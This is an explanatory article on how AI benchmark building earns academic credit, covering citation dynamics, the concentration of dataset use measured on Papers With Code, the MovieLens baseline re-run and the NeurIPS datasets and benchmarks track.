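# Academic publication and citation rewards for building AI benchmarks

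## How a benchmark earns its authors academic credit

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The people who build one usually describe it in a paper, and researchers who later test their systems on it usually cite that paper. Universities and research labs hire and promote people largely based on their papers and the influence of those papers, so a widely used benchmark can greatly help its authors' careers. It may be much less help to the careers of people who later check its answers or maintain its code.

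### The parts of a benchmark

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics that represent one or more tasks. A task is a problem to solve, such as naming the object in a photograph. A test dataset contains examples of that problem, separate from the system's training data, each with a reference answer. The metric turns the system's outputs into a number, such as the percentage that match the reference answers. Many benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public table that ranks systems by score. The best score so far is called the state of the art.

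CIFAR-10 is a simple case. It contains tiny images in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships, and a system scores by putting the test images in the right classes. The rules, as Moritz Hardt describes them in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, are that model builders may do anything they like with the training data, and the field ranks their models on the test data.

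CIFAR-10 is a capability benchmark: it measures how well a system performs a useful task. A safety benchmark is meant to measure harmful or unreliable behaviour, or resistance to misuse. The boundary between the two kinds is disputed.

### Papers, citations and the h-index

In computing, the most important papers are usually conference papers. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu et al., 2025) tells university leaders that conferences rank level with journals or above them, and that many accept fewer than a fifth of submissions. It lists datasets and benchmarks among the other high-impact ways to share research. The document was written for the Computing Research Association (CRA), a North American body of departments and labs. At least one department, Swarthmore's, submits the CRA document to its college's tenure committee to help with each case, according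 to its *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*.

Written promotion policies list citations as a criterion less often than the number of publications. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, examined 532 policies for promotion to full professor, from universities and government agencies in 121 countries. The number of publications was a criterion in 61% of the policies, while citations were a criterion in 26% of the universities' policies and 33% of the national ones. The policies span all disciplines and do not cover first jobs or company labs. They also don't show how many committee members look up a candidate's citation count anyway.

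Committees that do count citations can use different measures, and the choice matters a great deal for benchmark authors. *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (Hirsch, 2005) proposed the h-index, which is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. A researcher with ten papers of 12 citations each has an h-index of 10 and a total of 120 citations. If one of those papers becomes a standard benchmark and reaches 5,000 citations, the total rises to 5,108 but the h-index stays at 10. Hirsch meant the index to limit the effect of papers like this, because a few "big hits" with many co-authors can inflate a total.

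### How a score becomes a citation

To publish a better way to classify images, a team has to show that its method beats existing ones. The comparison only works on data that the rival methods have also been tested on, so the team runs its method on an existing benchmark, reports its score next to the rivals' scores, and cites the paper that introduced the benchmark. The author checklist for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, also instructs authors to cite the original paper behind any dataset they use. *THUNDER* (2025), a benchmark paper on microscope images of tissue, reproduces this checklist.

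A later team that wants to show its method is better has to use the same benchmark, because scores from different benchmarks can't be compared. Papers therefore keep citing the benchmark even after newer methods have replaced the older ones in their results tables. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that researchers typically use benchmarks they did not curate. Most of these citations therefore come from outside the team that built the benchmark.

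A hypothetical example shows how much lasting use matters. A field publishes 2,000 papers in its first year and grows by 20% a year. A benchmark appears in 5% of papers every year. A method released at the same time does better at first, with 10% of papers citing it as a baseline (an existing method that a new one must beat), but only for two years.

| Year | Papers in the field | Benchmark: new citations | Benchmark: total | Method: new citations | Method: total |
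|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 120 | 220 | 240 | 440 |
| 3 | 2,880 | 144 | 364 | 0 | 440 |
| 4 | 3,456 | 173 | 537 | 0 | 440 |
| 5 | 4,147 | 207 | 744 | 0 | 440 |

The benchmark starts at half the method's citation rate and overtakes it in total citations in the fourth year. Growth in the field helps, but the benchmark would overtake the method without it. If the field stayed at 2,000 papers a year, a benchmark with share *s* would draw level after 2*m*/*s* years (four in this case), where *m* is the method's share during its two good years.

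The result depends on the assumptions. With a share of 1% instead of 5%, the benchmark would collect about 149 citations in five years, a third of the method's total. If researchers dropped the benchmark after three years, it would collect 364, still fewer than the method. A method that becomes a standard component of later systems can also gather citations for as long as any benchmark.

How long a benchmark stays useful depends partly on when it saturates, meaning that leading systems all score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were most consistently associated with saturation. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) warn in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that some benchmarks stay in use after they have stopped measuring progress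 properly, so their authors presumably continue to collect citations.

The pressure to report scores also differs between subfields. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of computer scientists, all three participants from language processing said that reviewers expect a comparison with the state of the art. Participants from human-computer interaction felt no such pressure, and neither did those from systems and privacy, where formal guarantees matter more. Three people is a very small sample, but the contrast is what one would expect if reviewers' demands drive citations to benchmarks.

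### Most new benchmarks get little

The example assumed that 5% of a field would adopt the benchmark, and very few benchmarks reach that level. Ott and colleagues gathered 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, each with at least one reported result. Only 1,935, or 51%, had results from three or more points in time. Their source, the website Papers With Code, missed some published scores, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. Use was also heavily concentrated on a few datasets.

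More recent counts look similar. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 152 papers on models for satellite and aerial images and found 401 benchmarks, most of which appeared in only one or two papers. The number that appeared in a single paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and placed seven in its "Popular" tier, which requires a benchmark to be a community standard or have many citations.

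Most papers of every kind get few citations, so none of this makes a benchmark less likely to be cited than any other paper. Across ten computing conferences, *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) found that the ten most-cited papers at each received 47% of citations on average, while the bottom half received between 9% and 17%. A fair test would have to compare benchmark papers with other papers from the same venue and year.

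Part of the inequality may be self-reinforcing. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect, the tendency of already prominent authors or works to attract further credit. Benchmarks seem especially prone to it. A researcher who wants to compare a new method with ten earlier ones will pick the benchmark on which those ten already have scores, and the added result makes that benchmark more useful to the next researcher. A better benchmark released later starts with no scores to compare against. A skewed distribution alone does not prove that this has happened, because good benchmarks would be used more than bad ones even if every researcher chose independently.

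### The low status of data work

Older evidence counts against the citation argument. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners for about 75 minutes each between May and July 2020. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. All applied AI in areas where mistakes can hurt people or other living things, such as cancer detection, road safety and poaching prevention.

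Sambasivan and colleagues looked for data cascades, their term for problems in data that compound and cause damage later, often after deployment. In one case, slight movements of roadside cameras made a system fail to detect traffic violations. In the study, 92% of practitioners reported at least one cascade and 45.3% reported two or more. The researchers trace much of this to incentives. Participants said that working on models led to prestige and advancement, because model papers brought citations and made people competitive for jobs and research residencies. Careful data work was slow and hard for anyone else to see. The paper's title, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work," quotes a participant who worked on healthcare in India.

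Only nine of the 53 interviewees worked in academia, and most of the data work the interviewees described was collecting and cleaning data for a particular product, rather than releasing a public test set. Sambasivan and colleagues do mention benchmarks, but they write that the field relegates datasets to benchmark publications and to conference tracks outside the mainstream. NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in the same year. The interviews are therefore good evidence that practitioners saw data work as low in status around 2020, but weak evidence about how a successful benchmark benefits its authors.

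Papers that share a dataset can earn fewer citations than other papers, as a study of one software engineering conference found. The Mining Software Repositories conference, where researchers study records of how people write software, has had a track since 2013 for data papers, which mainly describe a dataset that others can use. In *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?*, Kotti, Kravvaritis and colleagues (2020) found 81 such papers from 2005 to 2018. They compared Scopus citations for 78 data papers and 78 of the conference's other papers, randomly sampled with the same spread of years. The data papers had a median of 5 citations and a mean of 9.8, compared with 10 and 16.9 for the other papers.

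Kotti and colleagues also read the citing studies and found that 440 of the 1,169 citations came with actual use of the data. No published study, including those by the datasets' own authors, had used 28 of the 81 datasets. One dataset, a collection of records from the code-hosting site GitHub, accounted for 165 of the 440 uses. The most-used data papers tended to keep or increase their use over the years, which Kotti and colleagues interpret as the Matthew effect. But the 108 authors and users who answered their survey ranked ease of use and data quality at the top of their reasons for choosing a dataset, and high citation counts near the bottom. Respondents may not notice, or may not admit, that a dataset's popularity influences them.

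Unlike AI benchmarks, most of these data papers offer raw material for new studies. Researchers can use other material if they prefer, and reviewers don't insist on a score. The comparison suggests that benchmarks' citation advantage comes from the obligation to compare results, and that datasets without that obligation are cited less than ordinary papers. But it covers only one conference in one field, with citations up to about 2018.

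### What a citation count misses

A citation count is a poor record of use even for a successful benchmark. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) points out that nobody keeps a central record of which benchmarks people run, so studies of adoption have to use substitutes such as citations.

Researchers sometimes use a dataset without citing it. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) examined 218 medical-imaging papers that used an existing public dataset and found that 47 referred to a dataset in some way other than a citation. In 11 instances, the dataset had no indexed publication to cite. Citation counts also miss use outside published papers. Hardt counts more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results, and adds that this figure leaves out the many test runs behind each paper and all the engineering work that relied on the dataset.

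Many papers cite a dataset without using it. Of the 1,169 citations of data papers at the Mining Software Repositories conference, 729 were of this kind, and about three quarters of those only mentioned the data paper as an example. *LAND* (2026), a study of 423 datasets for neuromorphic computing (hardware and sensors modelled on the nervous system), found that most of the yearly citations came from large review papers, while the median paper cited just one dataset.

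A citation also credits the wrong people for some of the work. Benchmark work consists of release (writing and publishing the tasks), validation (checking that questions, answers and scoring are correct and measure what they claim to), and maintenance (keeping data, code and results correct and usable after publication). A citation to the original paper rewards its authors for the release. Someone who later corrects a hundred wrong answers gets no citation credit unless the corrections are published as a separate paper and users cite that paper too.

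Much of this work remains to be done. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found documented quality problems, such as wrong labels or test questions that had leaked into training data, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks it compared. Solanke classed the code repositories of 137 of the 195 safety benchmarks as stale. Some of these repositories may hold finished test sets that need no changes, so 137 is an upper limit on how many are neglected.

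Formal guidance also classifies the three kinds of work differently. The CRA's advice to university leaders counts a benchmark as a research output. Its longer companion, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), puts managing code and data repositories under service, along with committee work, and recommends that employers recognise it there. Because citing software and databases is not yet standard practice, it suggests looking at their downloads and numbers of users. It also warns that people can write popular software without making a significant intellectual contribution, and a sceptical committee could easily use that warning against a maintainer.

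### Three disputed questions

The academic rewards for building a benchmark are uneven and unpredictable. CIFAR-10 kept bringing its authors citations for years after the work was done, while the 28 unused datasets brought almost no return on months of effort. In the survey by Kotti and colleagues, 70% of data-paper authors put the work at between one and six months. People disagree about whether the field rewards benchmark building too much or too little, partly because they disagree about whether to judge by the most successful benchmarks or the average one, and partly because they disagree about whether the most successful benchmarks deserved their success.

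It is hard to tell whether safety benchmarks earn credit comparable to capability benchmarks. Solanke reports more than 2,600 citations for AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, although it was only released as a preprint. But the same paper also introduced a well-known method for breaking models' safeguards, and the total does not separate citations for the two. Older papers have also had longer to gather citations. Citation density, which is citations divided by the time since release, partly corrects for this.

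People still dispute whether anyone can build a career on validation and maintenance. Sambasivan and colleagues called on organisations to reward maintenance and dataset repairs in promotions, as they reward good software engineering. *From Papers to Progress* (2026) reports that hiring and publication in software engineering research favour novelty, while the small groups that maintain shared infrastructure don't get matching recognition. Lim and colleagues found criteria for professional service and recognition in roughly 60% to 70% of promotion policies, compared with 97% for research outputs. Those figures don't show whether a committee would ever let a strong record of service make up for having few papers.

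## Chasing top scores on a few datasets: the Papers With Code record

The academic rewards for building a benchmark are greatest when a whole field adopts it, and the best evidence of which benchmarks fields have adopted comes from Papers With Code. Researchers at Facebook AI Research created this website to link machine-learning papers to the datasets they used and the scores they reported. Anyone could add a task or a result, as long as the result had appeared in a preprint, conference paper or journal. Once someone had added a dataset, the site's software searched for preprints that mentioned it.

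Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used this record to measure how much researchers concentrate on the same few datasets. The copy they downloaded on 16 June 2021 linked 60,647 papers to 4,384 datasets. By a cautious count, 3,760 of the datasets had fewer than five papers each, while eight had more than 500. The eight included ImageNet (labelled photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits) and SQuAD (questions about short texts).

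The software's matches were unreliable because a paper that only mentioned a dataset's name could be matched to it. Koch and colleagues therefore dropped matches where the paper and the dataset had no task in common, and they ignored datasets used only by their makers. They then counted each dataset a paper used as one usage. Their sample for tracing where datasets come from has 43,140 usages from 26,535 papers and 1,933 datasets.

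To study concentration, they sorted papers into task communities, groups of papers on the same problem, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition. They kept the 133 broad tasks with more than 34 papers, the median size. This sample includes 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets.

### Measuring concentration

Koch and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when a community uses all its datasets equally and 1 when a single dataset gets all the use. If a community uses *n* datasets, *xᵢ* is the number of usages of dataset *i*, and *x̄* is the average number of usages, then:

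*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

Suppose a community has five datasets and 100 usages, split 58, 20, 11, 6 and 5. The ten pairs of datasets differ by 38, 47, 52, 53, 9, 14, 15, 5, 6 and 1, which add up to 240. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the top of the fraction is 480. The bottom is 2 × 25 × 20 = 1,000, and *G* is 0.48. With so few datasets the formula can't get near 1, since even a dataset with practically all the use would only push *G* to about 0.8. Koch and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying by *n*/(*n* − 1), here 5/4, which gives 0.60. Other ways of splitting the same 100 usages give these results:

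| How five datasets share 100 usages | Corrected Gini |
|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 |
| 48, 24, 13, 8, 7 | 0.49 |
| 58, 20, 11, 6, 5 | 0.60 |
| 96, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.95 |

The median task community in 2020 had a Gini coefficient of 0.60. For comparison, Koch and colleagues cite 0.41 for incomes in the United States and 0.63 for South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures.

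Concentration also grew, with a predicted rise of 0.113 between 2015 and 2020 in a regression that held the size and age of the tasks constant. That is about the difference between the second and third rows of the table, where the leading dataset's share of use rises from 48% to 58%. The rise also appeared with a different measure of evenness and across all 269 broad tasks on the site, except in the smallest. Concentration grew more slowly in language processing than in other fields, and whether it grew there at all depended on the version of the model.

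Some of the rise in the Gini coefficient may come from changes in Papers With Code's coverage. Koch and colleagues checked the site against 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences and found 58.9% of them there. Those papers had 89.3% of the citations, so the missing ones were mostly rarely cited. But coverage rose from 38.9% of papers published in 2015 to 68.8% of those published in 2020, over the same years as the Gini coefficient. It is hard to know whether that raised or lowered the coefficient.

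Age also explains part of the concentration, since older datasets have had more time to gain users. Ott and colleagues used a later copy of the same data and found that the top 10% of language datasets and the top 5% of vision datasets accounted for half the use in their fields, counted in papers. Among datasets with first results in 2018, about a fifth still accounted for half the use (22% for language and 21% for vision).

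These figures all overstate the odds of success for somebody deciding whether to build a dataset, because Koch and colleagues' calculation did not include datasets that nobody else used.

### Borrowed datasets and twelve institutions

Koch and colleagues also checked whether communities use the datasets that their own members build. For each task they calculated how much of the use went to datasets from other tasks, and what share of the different datasets in use came from the task's own community. The medians were:

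| Field | Use going to borrowed datasets | Datasets built for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methodology (such as transfer learning) | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

The typical community builds most of its datasets itself but runs most of its tests on other communities' datasets. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers used a dataset developed for that task. Many used ImageNet, which was designed for recognising and locating objects.

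Borrowing brings the makers of famous datasets citations from fields they never planned for, but it hurts specialists whose better-fitting datasets few people adopt. The sociologist Bernard Koch, the study's first author, gave a social reason for this in AIhub's interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), saying that researchers may know of a more appropriate dataset but need a widely recognised one for their paper to have legitimacy. The data can't show how common this is. They also don't separate papers that import a dataset unchanged from papers that contribute new labels to it.

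The best-known finding is that twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 usages. Koch and colleagues credited each dataset to the institution of its paper's last author, so a joint project counts for only one institution. When they relaxed their matching rules and counted 78,289 usages, the number of institutions fell to nine: Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, Max Planck, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago.

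Koch told AIhub that these institutions mostly get their usages from one or two datasets each, so the finding about institutions doesn't prove that a dataset from Stanford succeeds because it comes from Stanford. It largely reflects the finding that a few datasets were enormously successful, and those datasets came from rich institutions. Money is one obvious reason. Koch said that a really good dataset can cost millions of dollars, and few places own driving logs or medical records. Koch and colleagues suggest that a Matthew effect is also at work, with successful benchmarks and their elite makers gaining outsized stature. They did not test this, which would require comparing similar datasets from famous and obscure institutions.

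### What a top score buys

State-of-the-art chasing means choosing and presenting research mainly to beat the best reported score. Koch's interview gives a simple reason why this benefits researchers. Perhaps five graduate students can read a specialised paper, go through its code and judge the contribution in detail. A record score makes the contribution clear to everyone else, presumably including many reviewers.

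Koch and Peterson (2024) go further in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, writing that record results gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the major machine-learning venues. Their evidence is interviews and history. They did not compare accepted papers with rejected ones, and "necessary" is probably too strong. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, describe the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a method in which two networks train against each other to produce realistic images. The paper explicitly made no claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited works in machine learning.

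Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) repeats the complaint in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, arguing that rewards for record scores favour labs with the most computing power and data, because small groups can rarely afford the experiments needed to set a record. Diaz-Rodriguez asks reviewers to stop rejecting work mainly because it sets no new record, but doesn't measure how often they do so.

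Competing for top scores gives researchers another reason to use established datasets. The first team to report a score on a new dataset automatically holds the record, which earns little recognition, so the citations go to the makers of older datasets.

Many of these citations come from the same groups. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, examined about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks from Papers With Code. They grouped the researchers and institutions that produced the results into communities, linking them by more than shared authorship. Communities were more likely to improve the best score if they included both universities and companies, spanned several institutions and kept submitting results. Ott and colleagues summarise the record-setters as mostly long-term collaborations between American or Asian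 universities and large tech companies such as Google or Facebook.

Perseverance may help because a team that has already set up a benchmark can try its next idea with little extra work. Strong teams may also keep entering because they keep winning. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that their results don't extend beyond the popular benchmarks they selected. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which took part in the study, wrote in *AI research* (2021) that as a benchmark becomes more influential, more careers and project funding may depend on doing well on it. That is plausible, but the study tracked scores and affiliations, not what happened to the researchers' jobs.

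### Whether the chase narrows research

The prize for a top score was originally money. Koch and Peterson trace benchmarking to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which in the 1980s wanted to know whether speech-recognition research was worth paying for. In 1985 a programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe a recording they had never heard. The most accurate team would get the grant, and all of them would have to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University, the only other entrant. The statistical approach, which theory-minded linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", beat the rule-based system decisively the next year in a larger field.

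Koch and Peterson think this arrangement first made AI research productive and later made it narrow. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. The number of papers on deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) then rose sharply. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates for different techniques from 1993 to 2018. They found that the rates for techniques other than deep learning stayed roughly flat after 2013, so those techniques made up a shrinking share of a fast-growing field.

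They partly blame career incentives. If a contribution counts only when it sets a record, the safest choice is to slightly improve the current record-holder. A researcher who starts from an unfashionable method has to make up for the years of tuning that others have put into popular methods before the new idea can compete. Lotfi and colleagues give machine translation as an example. Researchers had tried neural approaches by 1997, but statistical systems led for many more years, until computing power, data and training methods had caught up.

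It is hard to tell how much benchmarks contributed to the narrowing, because no comparison field had the same hardware and data but judged papers differently. Koch and Peterson also point to graphics processors, very large datasets and money from Google and Facebook, which all arrived at about the same time as the boom. Deep learning might have taken over without leaderboards, simply because it worked better. Koch and Peterson call it unanswerable whether a monoculture (their word for a field that pursues one approach) produces knowledge better or worse than open-ended research.

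Whether or not that is settled, the argument about careers requires only that researchers expect records to be rewarded, and the interviews support this reasonably well. However, Bernard Koch co-wrote both this history and the 2021 dataset study, so the two are less independent than they look.

### The MovieLens re-run

Rewards for new records can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions from a shared benchmark, as Rendle, Zhang and Koren found in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019). They re-ran old methods on MovieLens 10M, a collection of ten million film ratings. A system trains on 90% of the ratings and predicts the other 10%. Its score is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared prediction error, so lower is better.

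For about five years, papers at leading conferences had reported steady progress on this benchmark. Their new methods clearly beat older ones such as matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each film a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. But some of the older methods' scores looked odd. Papers listed two versions of matrix factorisation at 0.8256 and 0.803, although they are essentially the same. A Bayesian version, which averages over many plausible sets of numbers, was among the worst, even though it had been the best way to fit such models in an earlier contest.

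Rendle and colleagues set up the old methods carefully. For the ordinary version, they tried eight combinations of the learning rate (how far each training step moves the numbers) and the regularisation (a penalty that keeps the numbers small), and chose between them using a held-out twentieth of the training data. Then they lengthened the lists from 16 numbers to 512. The Bayesian version needed less tuning, and they mainly gave it longer lists and more rounds of sampling. They also added information, such as the date of each rating, that researchers had known for about a decade to be useful.

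| Method | Error in earlier papers | Error in the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix factorisation | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| The same, with dates | – | 0.7587 |
| The same, with dates and viewing history | – | 0.7523 |
| The same, also with each film's list of viewers | – | 0.7485 |
| Best of the newer methods (2017) | 0.7634 | not re-run |

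Plain Bayesian matrix factorisation tied with the best newer method, as their 0.0001 gap is too small to matter. With dates added, it was clearly better. The full version beat the 2017 record by 0.0149, compared with 0.0181 for all the published progress from 2013 to 2017. In the two rows with viewing history, the system's input included which films people had rated in the test data, but not the ratings themselves. Rendle and colleagues took this rule from the earlier contest and report that a stricter version did slightly worse.

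They did not retune the newer methods, and they accept that those might improve too. They were also not neutral, since Koren had introduced two of the old techniques that did so well and Rendle had written the software that ran them. Their success with methods they knew well fits their main point, that getting a good result from a method takes experience with it. A team promoting a new method has little experience with its rivals' methods and little reason to acquire it.

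The usual safeguards didn't help. The data were public, the test was simple, and many papers reported statistically significant improvements. Significance tests only measure how much a result varies within one set-up, so a badly tuned method can give consistently bad results.

Rendle and colleagues blame how research is rewarded. Conferences judge papers on novelty, and a good result from a well-known method is hard to publish, so researchers don't spend time on it. They contrast this with the earlier Netflix Prize, in which the video company offered money for a 10% reduction in its own system's error. The winning method didn't have to be new, so contestants kept improving plain matrix factorisation, and its published error on one of the contest's test sets fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985. That drop is slightly larger than the leading teams' improvement between the 2007 and 2008 prizes, from 0.8712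 to 0.8616.

Re-running old methods to check their results earns researchers little credit, as does correcting the answers in a test set. The makers of MovieLens lost no citations in the meantime, because a paper can cite their dataset whether or not its comparisons are well tuned.

### The case for sharing benchmarks

Rendle and colleagues wanted more standardisation, not less reliance on shared benchmarks, and they wanted individual authors to stop running every old method themselves. Research on satellite and aerial images suggests that without standardisation, papers often use different benchmarks. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* examined 152 papers and found that the average paper took only 27% of its benchmarks from the ten most popular. Of the 143 papers it could compare in this way, 50 used none of the ten.

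Even papers that used the same dataset couldn't always be compared. The audit found 252 cases where at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, apparently under the same procedure. Most agreed closely, but in 47 cases the scores differed by five points or more. One model scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another. The papers often left out details of the set-up, so a reader can't tell whether somebody made a mistake or the tests were different. The audit recommends a common core of tests and a shared program that everybody runs.

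Shared benchmarks also let outsiders take part. Koch and colleagues point out that a rich institution can pay for a dataset once, after which anyone can use it, although training competitive models remains expensive. Strong benchmark results can also win acceptance for methods that a field's established figures doubt, as happened with the 1987 speech contest and again with ImageNet. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a lot of stigma until striking results on a broadly understood benchmark changed minds. Deep learning therefore gained acceptance through the same tests that critics now say protect it.

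Critics also worry that researchers who all tune their systems to one dataset will learn its quirks and nothing else. The evidence, though limited, favours the benchmarks. Vanschoren's 2025 slides, *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, describe an experiment called ImageNot, which used a dataset with the same size and number of classes as ImageNet but completely different pictures and noisier labels. Models scored lower on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Rendle and colleagues likewise saw very little sign of such overfitting on the Netflix data after more than ten years. Both examples concern which method is better. They don't show that a high score means a system will work in a hospital or on a road, and they don't address biased data. In his essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all the criticisms, including the ethical objections, and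 still defends benchmarks on their results.

The defence is convincing on comparing methods but much weaker on the narrowing of research. A common test helps a field choose between methods that all aim at the same score. It can't help judge an idea that is valuable for something the test doesn't measure, and a reviewer who insists on a record score will reject that idea. Most of the critics accept that common tests are useful for comparison, and object mainly to what reviewers ask for. Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks and add protected venues for work that can't be compared in this way, while Diaz-Rodriguez says that benchmarks should remain as instruments for testing ideas.

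Neither side can easily explain MovieLens. It was public, standardised and popular, as defenders want, yet results on it were misleading for years. The Netflix Prize used the same kind of data and the same measure of error, but it worked because Netflix paid for good results from old methods.

### Whether use is still concentrated

Papers With Code has since closed, so nobody can simply extend the 2021 calculation to the present. Two newer studies calculated Gini coefficients for single fields, but their figures are not comparable to the earlier 0.60 because they count different things.

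The audit of geospatial models found a Gini coefficient of 0.51 across 401 benchmarks, with a margin of error from 0.47 to 0.55 and no steady change after 2023. The coefficient measures how unequal the use is, and it can be high even when no benchmark has a large share. Here the three most popular benchmarks received only 10.6% of the 1,046 evaluations, whereas in the five-dataset example the leading dataset alone took 58%. A few geospatial benchmarks are fairly popular and hundreds appear once or twice, so the field has no common test. Benchmark authors in this field are unlikely to see their work widely adopted, and even the most popular benchmarks get a small share of the evaluations.

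*LAND*, the study of neuromorphic datasets, measured how unevenly each year's new citations were shared among all datasets at least a year old. The Gini coefficient rose slowly to 0.65 in 2025, its highest value. The calculation includes datasets with no new citations, which raises the figure compared with Koch and colleagues' method. Large reviews lower it because they cite many datasets at once (92 in one case). The 0.65 therefore can't be compared with Koch and colleagues' 0.60, but the rise is evidence that citations within the field are becoming more concentrated.

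Vanschoren, who helped set up the NeurIPS benchmark track, says in the same slides that most AI communities are moving towards fewer datasets, but that language-model benchmarks may be a recent exception because they saturate so quickly. Nobody can set a meaningful record on a saturated test, so researchers have to move to a new one. The slides include no numbers to support this. It does fit the earlier finding that language processing built more of its own datasets and concentrated more slowly, and Lotfi and colleagues' observation that the field responds to saturation by making new benchmarks.

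But fast replacement and heavy concentration can occur together. If most researchers in a field switched to the same new benchmark every two years, the yearly Gini would stay high even though the most popular benchmark kept changing. Testing this would require yearly counts of how often people use each language benchmark, and counts of papers would miss the benchmarks that AI companies highlight when they release a model.

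For benchmark authors, the speed of replacement matters as much as the concentration. If the hypothetical benchmark that appeared in 5% of papers had saturated and dropped out of use after two years, it would have collected only half as many citations as the rival method. Its authors could make up the difference by building a replacement that the field adopted.

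## The NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks

Researchers who build a new benchmark usually have to publish it before it can earn them much credit, and until 2021 NeurIPS accepted very few such papers. That year the conference opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) estimated that NeurIPS had recently accepted fewer than five papers a year that proposed new datasets, and about ten that compared algorithms across a wide range of datasets. In later slides, Vanschoren gave exact counts of 4 dataset papers and 10 benchmark papers among 1,903 accepted papers, or 0.7% in total.

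This count almost certainly describes the December 2020 conference, although the slides date it to 2021. Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, an independent tally, lists 1,899 accepted papers for 2020 and 2,334 for 2021, and Analytics India Magazine reports 2,344 for 2021. Vanschoren and Yeung also published their estimates months before the 2021 conference had accepted any papers.

The count doesn't measure how many such papers researchers submitted or published elsewhere. ImageNet first appeared at a computer vision conference and SQuAD at a natural language processing conference. So the 0.7% is good evidence that NeurIPS was a poor outlet for this work, but not that nobody was doing it.

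### Why the reward was a NeurIPS paper

Vanschoren and Yeung blamed both incentives and reviewing. Good results on a few popular datasets helped get a paper accepted, while evaluations on less familiar, more realistic data were harder to publish. NeurIPS had also designed its reviewing for algorithms. Reviews were double-blind, so authors and reviewers were anonymous to each other. Anonymity is often impossible for a dataset, because the website that hosts it may identify the lab, and medical data may be available only to people with credentials. The usual guidelines also left out checks that a dataset needs, such as how its makers collected it, whether it is biased and whether it will stay available. Vanschoren claimed in his slides that such obstacles alone had led to the rejection of most good work of this kind, but he gave no figures.

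Vanschoren considered it difficult to invent a new form of credit for data work, which practitioners at the time saw as low in status. The slides mention altmetrics, measures of attention such as downloads and online mentions, and then propose "new (old) incentives: NeurIPS papers!" The reasoning is that a download count helps a job candidate only if the hiring committee knows what counts as a high number, while committees in machine learning already know how much a NeurIPS paper should count.

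This only works if committees regard the track's papers as real NeurIPS papers. In the track's first call for papers, NeurIPS promised that reviewing would be as stringent as in the main conference, and it gave two of the track's papers awards that year. The first year's papers appeared in separate proceedings. Since 2022, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* page, the track's papers have appeared in the main proceedings, so on a CV they look much like any other NeurIPS paper. Some committee members probably still make a distinction, but there is little evidence either way.

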